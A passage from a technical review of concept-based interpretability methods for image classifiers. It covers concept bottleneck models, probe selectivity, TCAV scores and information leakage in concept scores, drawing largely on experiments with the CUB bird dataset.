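| Ordinary bottleneck, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, COCO objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, CUB birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings, CUB birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the birds, masking the part an attribute describes changed the detector's score by 0.113 on average, and masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The first figure is about as large as it could be expected to be. Only about one in ten processed attributes is present in a given bird, so even an ideal detector, whose score fell from 1 to 0 whenever its part disappeared, would change by only about 0.1 on average. The second figure, however, should be near zero. The model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was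 masked, and even large masks barely changed its confident predictions about tails. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

Raman and colleagues suggest that the detectors infer the tail's colour from the head and body. The detectors may have to do this on CUB, because some photographs are labelled with the tail's colour even though the tail is hidden.

Their harshest test searches for the change outside a concept's region that moves its score the most. They ran it on pictures with a square or a triangle in each position, chosen independently so that one shape gives no information about another. All the models classified the shapes perfectly, yet changes elsewhere in the picture could move the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer models. When the researchers only covered part of the picture, a seven-layer model still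 depended mainly on the right shape (first row of the masking table). The search finds patterns that ordinary pictures may never contain, so it measures vulnerability to deliberate manipulation better than it measures what a detector normally responds to.

A third test compares a concept's scores across images that have the same label for it. The largest differences in score shrank when the training set included more combinations of concepts. These images also differ within the concept's own region, so the test partly measures ordinary detection errors. Still, the result fits the bound above, since a training set with many combinations leaves fewer reliable clues.

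### The choice of labelled dataset

A probe can also learn substitutes for a concept from the images used to define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined one ResNet-18 scene classifier with two labelled datasets from Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

They used Network Dissection to name 123 of the classifier's units, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For 60 units, the two names were very different. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also described the scene classes by fitting the classifier's answers to the concept labels. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

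Ramaswamy and colleagues then trained one CAV per dataset for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

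The detectors could respond to the same property even if their vectors are nearly perpendicular, because a classifier's direction also depends on the noise it cancels out. A more direct test is to train the "rock" detector on ADE20k and measure its accuracy on Pascal. If it is still accurate there, it probably responds to something that rocks in both datasets share.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a labelled dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes the readings more relevant to the images the network normally receives, but it can also preserve the correlations that cause a detector to respond to the wrong concept. For example, if every beak in the training data belongs to a bird, a similar dataset won't separate beaks from birds.

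### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Explanations often rely on the assumption that a network recognises simple concepts first and combines them into a class, for example by using a bathtub to classify a room as a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to recognise than classes by comparing linear concept detectors, trained on the activations of a ResNet-18, with classifiers for the classes. They used normalised average precision, which is higher when images with the concept rank above the others and is adjusted for how common each concept is.

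| Labels | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in one explanation of it scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". A concept detector may therefore learn to recognise the class instead of the concept. For example, a "bathtub" detector may learn to recognise bathrooms if they are easier to recognise than bathtubs and most bathtubs in the training images are in bathrooms.

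The comparison favours the classes somewhat, because whole networks had learned to predict them, while each concept had only a linear detector trained on existing activations. Hard concepts can also contribute to an easy class, since several detectors with independent errors can be more reliable together than alone. So a network may still recognise bathrooms by their contents, but given this result, an explanation that cites bathtubs needs evidence that the detector responds to bathtubs.

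### Reading a concept from the layer or learning to compute it

A probe with many adjustable weights may itself learn the concept from the image information that the layer retains. Its accuracy then reflects its own training as much as the network's. Schwalbe notes that researchers generally use a detector's performance as a proxy for how well a layer encodes a concept, so this possibility affects much of the literature.

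In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test of whether a detector responds to the concept its label names. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained detectors called probes to identify which of 45 parts of speech a word was from these numbers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. It can still do well on new sentences, because the same words occur again. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

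| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could memorise nearly any labels. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

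A control task for images needs a similar structure. If a researcher gives each photograph its own random label, a probe can learn nothing that applies to new photographs, and its held-out accuracy will be about 50%. It is more revealing to give all photographs of a species the same random label, which a probe can predict for new photographs by recognising the species. If a probe reproduces CUB's "black wings" labels for 95% of held-out photographs and random species labels for 93%, its success with "black wings" requires little more than recognising the species.

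*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a control that keeps more of the pattern in the real labels. Its probes predict success from a language model's activations. Because success rates differ between positions, the probes could score well just by detecting which position an activation comes from. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The equivalent for birds is to shuffle the "black wings" labels among photographs of one species. This works only if the labels describe individual photographs, because labels assigned to a whole species are identical and shuffling them changes nothing.

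### What simple probes leave unresolved

Hewitt and Liang's results support using simple probes, but even their linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. In its experiments, replacing the trained language model with a random one substantially lowered control accuracy for every kind of probe. Memorising a label for each word requires activations that make the word easy to identify, so selectivity depends on the layer too.

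Random labels also cannot reveal that a detector is responding to a correlated feature. A linear "zebra stripes" detector that responds to dry grass may do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong unless other tests have ruled out correlated features such as the grass.

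Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading and learning as a "false dichotomy". They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the images contain stripes, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.5 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.5 bits of information about stripes, and a better probe with a loss of 0.3 bits raises this lower bound to 0.7 bits. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

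But the same mathematics implies that a layer can't hold more information about stripes than the image does, since the network computes the layer from the image. So if "encodes" only means "contains information about", the pixels encode stripes at least as well as any layer. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted. Testing whether a simple function can extract a concept from a layer requires a simple probe, because a complex probe tests only whether the information is there at all.

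They also suggest measuring how much information the activations add to something already known. For language, they compared BERT, another language model, with the word's identity alone. By their estimates, BERT held more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. An image researcher could likewise measure how much a layer reveals about black wings once the species is known.

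### Swapping detectors between models

In a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor offers another test. If two models have both learned detectors for the same 112 bird concepts, one model's label predictor should work with the other model's scores. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez paired each label predictor (or "head") from their five CUB models, which they had trained jointly, with the detectors of the other four. With g for a model's detectors and f for its label predictor, the fall in accuracy when model a receives the detectors of model b is

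fall = accuracy of f_a(g_a(x)) − accuracy of f_a(g_b(x))

The original models identified 70.7% of the birds on average, and the swapped pairs 70.2%, so the swap lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. The result was very different on artificial pictures of coloured shapes when the researchers reduced λ, the weight of the concept loss. That task has five classes, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

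| λ | Accuracy with own detectors | Accuracy after swapping | Scores that match the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

When the concept labels had little weight in training, each model encoded the classes in its concept scores in its own way. Its label predictor could use these scores, but they no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Training each set of detectors with five label predictors at once raised the swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 to 48.6%.

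A fall in accuracy may mean that the models use different codes, or only that the new detectors are worse. One of the five bird models had weaker detectors, which reached 67.5% with their own label predictor and 66.9% with the label predictor of a model that had reached 71.6%. This is a fall of 4.7 points from the second model's result, but the weak detectors lost only 0.6 points by changing label predictors. Two sets of detectors could also rank images identically but return scores on different scales, which might cause errors in a label predictor trained on only one set. Comparing each set of scores with the concept labels helps to separate these causes.

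A small fall shows that the detectors are interchangeable, but not that they detect the right thing. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. Detectors trained separately could all respond to the blue, and swapping them would cause no fall. The result on CUB is therefore compatible with Raman and colleagues' finding that bird detectors hardly depend on the part named in their labels.

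### Naming a response is an interpretation

A person chooses a detector's name, even when the detector passes many tests. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a scene classifier with a unit that responds to airplanes. He argues that saying the network has learned the concept "airplane" takes human interpretation, because the same image regions fit several descriptions. For example, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

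Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at examples doesn't settle what a word refers to. A set of example images specifies part of a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, but leaves its meaning open. When labels come from a fixed list, the best match may also be wrong because the list lacks the right description. The unit labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with another may be such a case.

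Experiments can resolve some of this ambiguity. For example, testing the detector on images of a matt-painted glider and a shiny metal pipe would show whether it responds to airplanes or to shiny tubes. Räz recommends checking whether independent methods arrive at the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial datasets in which researchers control the intermediate concepts as well as the classes. Neither approach removes all the ambiguity, because any finite set of tests leaves alternative descriptions that fit equally well. A concept's name is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how the detector will respond to new images.

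### Checks that tell the explanations apart

Useful test images are those on which the competing explanations predict different scores. The table shows what three possible "beak" detectors would do.

| Test | Responds to beaks | Responds to birds | Responds to sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird against the sky, beak hidden | Low score | High score | High score |
| Turtle on sand, beak visible | High score | Low score | Low score |
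| Beak edited out of a bird photograph | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Bird moved from sky to forest | Little change | Little change | Score falls |

The first two tests use held-out data in which bird and beak are uncorrelated. The researcher collects equal numbers of images for all four combinations of bird and beak, rather than a random sample, and reports accuracy separately for each. The bird detector that was 95% accurate at the start would be right on only half of these images.

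An edited image changes one property of a photograph and keeps the rest the same. A detector may respond to the edit itself, so each edit needs a comparison edit, such as a mask of the same size over an unrelated part. Koh and colleagues edited photographs to put birds on unfamiliar backgrounds, and the higher concept error on these images suggests that the backgrounds affected some of the scores.

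Both checks depend on instance-level labels, which describe the individual image. Under a species-level label, a crow still counts as having black wings after someone has edited the wings out, so a detector that ignores the edit would count as correct. Instance-level labels also let the researcher test within a single species, where recognising the species no longer helps. A detector that can separate the black males of a species from its brown females must be using something other than the species. It could still be using the colour of the head, which the researcher can check by editing only the wings.

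## Do concept scores carry extra information, and does it matter?

A concept label for "black wings" is either yes or no, but a concept score can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose two bird species both have black wings, and a detector scores photographs of one at about 0.91 and the other at about 0.97. Both scores mean "present", but a label predictor can still tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.94. Researchers use the term "leakage" for this extra information.

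### Formal definitions

Formal definitions of leakage use mutual information, I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If the two species are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one a photograph shows. The score removes all of this uncertainty, even though the label "black wings" doesn't reduce it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a formal condition for each of two kinds of leakage. In these conditions, Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's score (or embedding) for it, Cⱼ is the label of another concept, and Y is the task label.

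- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The black-winged birds are an example of task leakage. If only the species with the higher wing scores has a hooked beak, the wing score also predicts beak shape, which is inter-concept leakage.

Because these conditions compare totals, they can miss leakage that replaces other information. Suppose four equally common species cover every combination of black or pale wings and hooked or straight beaks. The label for black wings gives 1 bit of information about the species. A "black wings" score that tracks only the beak also gives 1 bit, so it passes the test for task leakage. The test for inter-concept leakage would detect the problem only if someone has labelled the beaks.

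### Experiments that established the problem

Researchers first suspected that joint training caused leakage, because the task loss rewards scores that help to predict the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also occurs when the detectors are trained before the label predictor and without task labels. They trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five" on handwritten digits, then trained a label predictor to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always absent and their labels were useless for the task. The label predictor was still right on 69% of test digits, compared with 50% for guessing.

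This is possible because a score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary, so it also reflects other differences between images. An image's position along the direction in which the digit images varied most was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and it had a correlation of −0.72 with the scores for "is a four". This case is extreme because the detectors had no positive training examples. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even concepts defined by random boundaries leaked, and that leakage grew with the number of concepts. A useful score is therefore weak evidence that the concept itself is related to the task. For example, a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well in data where tremors and the disease are barely correlated.

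Leakage is greater when a necessary concept is missing. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. A network given the true labels for only two of them reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabelled neuron didn't solve the problem, because that neuron often didn't learn the missing concept. Leakage also remained with concept whitening. Each axis still carried information about other concepts, partly because later layers receive a whole grid of values for the axis and partly because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

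### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared several remedies for leakage on the CUB birds and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever" that the researchers derived from patients' vital signs. In the table, "soft" models pass probabilities to the label predictor, and λ is the weight of the concept loss.

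| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: task accuracy | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Binary | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Binary, with dependence between concepts | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

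The concept columns give the share of inputs for which the model gets every concept right, which is a strict measure. If errors were independent, a bird model with 94% accuracy on each of the 112 concepts would get all of them right only 0.1% of the time. The concept scores of the model in the second row could therefore still carry information, but it made far more concept errors than the others while identifying species almost as well as the best one.

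**Independent training** leaves the extra information in the scores, but the label predictor doesn't learn to use that information because it is trained on true concept labels. Here, independent training lowered accuracy on the bird images by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 in Koh and colleagues' original experiments.

**Binary scores** limit the extra information further. The label predictor again learns from true yes-or-no labels. For a new image, the model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 for black wings then differ only in how often the wings are drawn as black. This model was 3.2 points less accurate than the best soft model on the birds and 1.4 points less accurate on the hospital records. The bird comparison probably understates the loss of accuracy, because the binary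 models had a two-layer label predictor and the soft models had a linear one. Binary values don't rule out leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a lot about an image, much as a series of yes-or-no questions can narrow down an object.

**Modelling dependence between concepts** recovers most of the lost accuracy. If "fur" and "scales" each have a probability of 0.5 and the model draws them separately, a quarter of the draws contain both. Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one at a time and feed the values already drawn into each new prediction, so the model can learn that fur rules out scales. On the birds, this brought task accuracy to within a point of the best soft model. They report that training took about 4.6 hours, compared with about 53 minutes for a soft model.

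This remedy works only if the concept list contains enough information for the task. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* compares models on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A binary bottleneck identified 47.9% of the birds. A stochastic bottleneck, which models how the concept scores vary together, identified 49.0%.

A **side channel** supplies information missing from the concept list. Havasi and colleagues add up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no values, which the model learns and passes to the label predictor along with the concepts. When they trained with only some of the concepts, the side channel made binary models as accurate as soft joint ones. If a user excludes the side channel, a small extra network estimates the unlabelled values from the concepts alone, and accuracy returns to that of a model without a side channel.

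To measure how much the concepts leave out, they define a completeness score:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

where X is the image. If the concepts give 3 bits of information about the species, and the concepts and image together give 4, completeness is 0.75.

Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make corrections ineffective. In these experiments, corrections worked about as well as in a model trained on all the concepts, except on CUB when training included only one or two groups of concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) nevertheless treat the side channel as a source of leakage and propose three ways to reduce it. The side channel's information isn't in the concept scores, but the result is similar because the model's answer still depends on something the named concepts don't show.

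### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what the scores reveal about the task beyond all the true concept labels together:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

They estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the task label. One receives only the true concept labels, and the other also receives the model's concept scores. If their average losses on held-out data are 1.2 and 0.7 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.5 bits. This measure detects the "black wings" score that tracks only the beak, even if nobody has labelled beaks.

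To test the method, Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as they reduced this amount, most reliably when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which true mutual information can't be. This happens when the classifier with more inputs predicts worse than the one with fewer. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing models than to giving an exact number of bits. The evidence for it comes mainly from artificial data.

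The measure can't detect leakage on the processed CUB labels. These labels identify the species perfectly, so H(Y | C) is zero and the scores can't add information about the species. Testing whether a CUB model uses more than the visible concepts requires labels for the individual photographs.

### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify species from the 112 original annotations of each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. A model that uses only the concepts could exceed 37.5%, because the annotations are noisy and a detector's scores may capture degrees of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label omits, but the large gap still needs explaining.

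The extra information could be in the concept scores or bypass them. To test for a bypass, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the species from a model's concept scores and compared their accuracy with the model's own.

| Model | Concept labels used | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% |
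| Ordinary bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embeddings | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% |

With per-image labels, a classifier given only the concept embedding model's visible scores was 15 points less accurate than the model itself. A classifier given the embeddings closed this gap, so the embeddings contain the missing information. An ordinary bottleneck predicts only from its scores, so its smaller gaps probably reflect differences between its own classifier and the one trained on its scores.

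Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each detector could use to find out how species information enters the scores. They trained the detectors only on concept labels and then predicted the species from the scores.

| Area each detector can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
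| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell by 29 points and concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the species information in the scores therefore seems to come from beyond the small area where a feature such as a beak appears. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the small-patch networks differ from the standard one in other ways. Adding the task loss to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%, so joint training also adds species information to the scores.

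Even with small patches, detectors often used the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part in 80% of the tests for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The detectors often used the head to predict features elsewhere. With per-image labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part in 59% of the tests for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

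Saralajew and colleagues found that blurring the relevant body part barely changed a concept embedding model's concept scores but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

### The case for allowing leakage

Critics argue that leakage makes explanations incomplete, because the concept scores don't show a reader how the model reached its answer, and that it makes corrections unpredictable. If someone confirms that a bird has black wings and the model replaces 0.97 with 1, it loses the information that distinguished the two species. In experiments by Havasi and colleagues, soft joint and sequential models quickly lost accuracy as true values replaced their predicted concepts, and they still made mistakes when every concept was correct.

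Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to one must ignore useful information in the image. On CUB with 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 extra unlabelled neurons identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about equally accurate (AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the bottleneck).

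Missing concepts may explain only part of this difference. In the 22-concept comparison from *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a linear classifier given the true concept labels identified 84.9% of the birds correctly. Much of the bottleneck's shortfall must therefore come from errors in predicting those labels. Extra information helps compensate for these errors as well as for unlisted concepts.

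Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. R is the part of the model's representation that corrections don't change, C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction to concept i replaces, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that R preserves whatever the image reveals about the task beyond the concepts. Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the task is in the part that a correction replaces. To encourage both, he adds a loss to training that sets every concept to its true value and penalises the model if its task prediction is still wrong:

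L_int = average of L_Y(task prediction with all concepts corrected, y)

He proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. His argument for localisation is a hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the corrected value is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

Corrections raised the large hybrid model's accuracy considerably when it was trained with the added loss, but hardly affected it otherwise. After several corrections, the hybrid trained with this loss was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected. This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective.

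Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent bottlenecks share when trained from different random starting points. He concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as a model without leakage does. But this comparison ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights. The hybrid's 26-point lead suggests that its unlabelled neurons influence many predictions.

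### Correcting only some of the concepts

A person will rarely check every concept, and a loss computed with all concepts corrected doesn't directly control what happens when only a few are. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

harm(S) = average task loss after correcting S − average task loss before any correction

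They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. To see how a side channel can cause harm, suppose the task is to decide whether a bird belongs to a black-winged species. The wing detector is always wrong in the 10% of photographs taken in shadow and always right in the rest. If a side channel records the shadow, the label predictor can learn to reverse the wing score in shadow and so get every prediction right. When a person corrects the wing scores, the label predictor still reverses them in shadow, and accuracy falls to 90%. Both conditions for benign leakage hold exactly here, provided that shadow is equally common for both kinds of bird.

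Training with L_int would penalise this rule, because it fails once the wing score is correct. With 50 concepts, however, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, and L_int covers only the one in which all 50 are correct. Verghese and colleagues therefore add another loss, which penalises any increase in task loss when one more concept is corrected:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

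They tested both losses on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they trained hybrid models and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. An order counts as harmful if the average task loss rises above its starting value at any point before the last correction.

| Measure | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful paths | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of the largest harm before the last correction | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
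| Task accuracy before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |

With L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, whereas it raised the loss by 0.0198 in models trained without either loss term. But most paths to that point increased the loss at some stage. The 91.2% counts a path however small the increase, and the increases were small on average, so the figure makes the harm look worse than it was. The losses are also averaged over many images, so they don't show how badly a correction can affect the prediction for one bird. Harm was more common when the concept set left out more information about the species, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

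The results weaken his proposal but don't overturn it. Training on corrected concepts preserves the benefit of correcting every concept, but correcting only some of them can still do harm. He co-wrote this paper, so he is revising his position as well as testing it.

He is also a co-author of *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which addresses the fact that a correction normally leaves the side channel unchanged. Its model extends the stochastic bottleneck's joint normal distribution to the unlabelled values, so correcting a concept also updates those that vary with it:

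new average of r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected scores − μ_c)

Here μ_r and μ_c are the predicted averages of the unlabelled values and the concept scores, Σ_rc describes how the two vary together, and Σ_cc describes how the concept scores vary with one another. In the shadow example, correcting the wing score could also change the value that caused the label predictor to reverse it, if the model had learned the two are related.

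On CUB with 22 concepts, this model identified 68.2% of the birds, compared with 64.8% for concept embeddings and 49.0% for the stochastic bottleneck without unlabelled values. With all concepts corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, while a linear classifier given the true concept labels reached 84.9%. The model therefore used information from the image in addition to the corrected concepts.

In the same experiment, with 500 unlabelled values, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy when the model was trained without L_int but raised it strongly when the model was trained with L_int. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's claim about average accuracy. However, the reported curves average over randomly chosen corrections, so they don't show whether particular sequences of corrections are harmful.

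### Which disagreements experiments can settle

Experiments can establish how often corrections make predictions worse and which training methods prevent it. The existing tests take corrections from dataset labels in random order. In practice, experts choose what to check and sometimes make mistakes, so corrections could make predictions worse more or less often than in these tests. Experiments can also test whether leaked information remains reliable when images change, for example at a new hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information could encourage shortcuts, but regards this as a general problem of deep networks.

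Whether a leaky model is "interpretable" depends on the definition, and Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the field hasn't agreed on one. He judges models by the accuracy of their concept scores, their response to corrections and their largest weights, and his hybrid model does well on these measures. But the model is not interpretable if the word means that a person can trace the whole answer to named concepts.

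He argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, with or without leakage. This seems to confuse explaining a bird's true species with explaining the model's answer. An incomplete list of concepts can't fully account for the species, but in a model without leakage it can still account for the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts controlled task leakage as a way to compensate for missing concepts, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. A "black wings" score that partly reflects the beak misleads readers, even if it improves accuracy.

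The side channel of Havasi and colleagues is a practical compromise because a user can get a prediction with or without it. If the two predictions agree, the named concepts are enough to support the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on something not on the concept list.

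## Does the network's prediction depend on a concept the detector finds?

A detector can read a concept perfectly from activations that the network then ignores. Take a layer with two neurons, where a₁ is the amount of stripes in a photograph and a₂ measures how horse-like the outline is. The network only has to tell zebras from fish and cars, and it computes its "zebra" output as

h = 2a₂

A photograph of a zebra produces the activations (1, 1) and an output of 2. The detector s = a₁ − 0.5 separates striped from unstriped photographs without error. But setting a₁ to 0 leaves the output at 2, because the outline alone is enough for this task. The layer may still carry information about stripes, for instance because the network was first trained on more varied images.

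Testing the detector's accuracy can't reveal this, because the test doesn't involve the part of the network after the layer.

### The TCAV score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, measures how a class output responds to a small step along a CAV. Let h be the function that the rest of the network applies to the activations a to get the class output, before any conversion to a probability. With the CAV v scaled to length 1, the directional derivative for an image x is

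S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the output rises with each activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a step of 0.1 along the CAV raises the output by about 0.014. In the two-neuron network, the gradient is (0, 2) for every image. A CAV that points exactly along the stripes neuron is (1, 0), so S is always 0.

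The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Suppose five zebra photographs have derivatives of 0.40, 0.10, 0.02, −0.30 and 0.05 along the "striped" CAV. Four are positive, so the score is 0.8. The mean derivative is only 0.054, because the negative value cancels more than half of the sum of the positive ones. If the 0.02 were −0.01 instead, the score would fall to 0.6, while the mean would fall only slightly, to 0.048.

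The score therefore measures how consistently a step along the CAV raises the output, not how much it raises it. Multiplying all five derivatives by 100 would leave the score at 0.8. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for the derivatives' sizes. Plotting the derivatives alongside the score would also show those sizes.

The score is even less informative when the output is linear in the chosen layer. If h(a) = w · a + b, the gradient is w for every image, so every image has the same derivative, w · v. The score is then 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. In ResNet-50, only averaging and one linear layer follow the last block, so a score computed on that block's output must be 0 or 1. A score of 1 there shows only that w · v is positive, though it may be tiny, and testing hundreds of images adds no further evidence.

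### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if someone picked both at random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues refit the detector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. Each refit gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value to expect if the signs of the derivatives are random:

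t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of refits)

The average score matters as much as the result of the significance test. If ten refits give an average of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, t is about 3.8, which is strong evidence that the true mean differs from 0.5. If 500 refits give an average of 0.515 with the same standard deviation, t is about 3.4, which is also statistically significant, even though a step along the CAV raises the output for barely more than half of the images.

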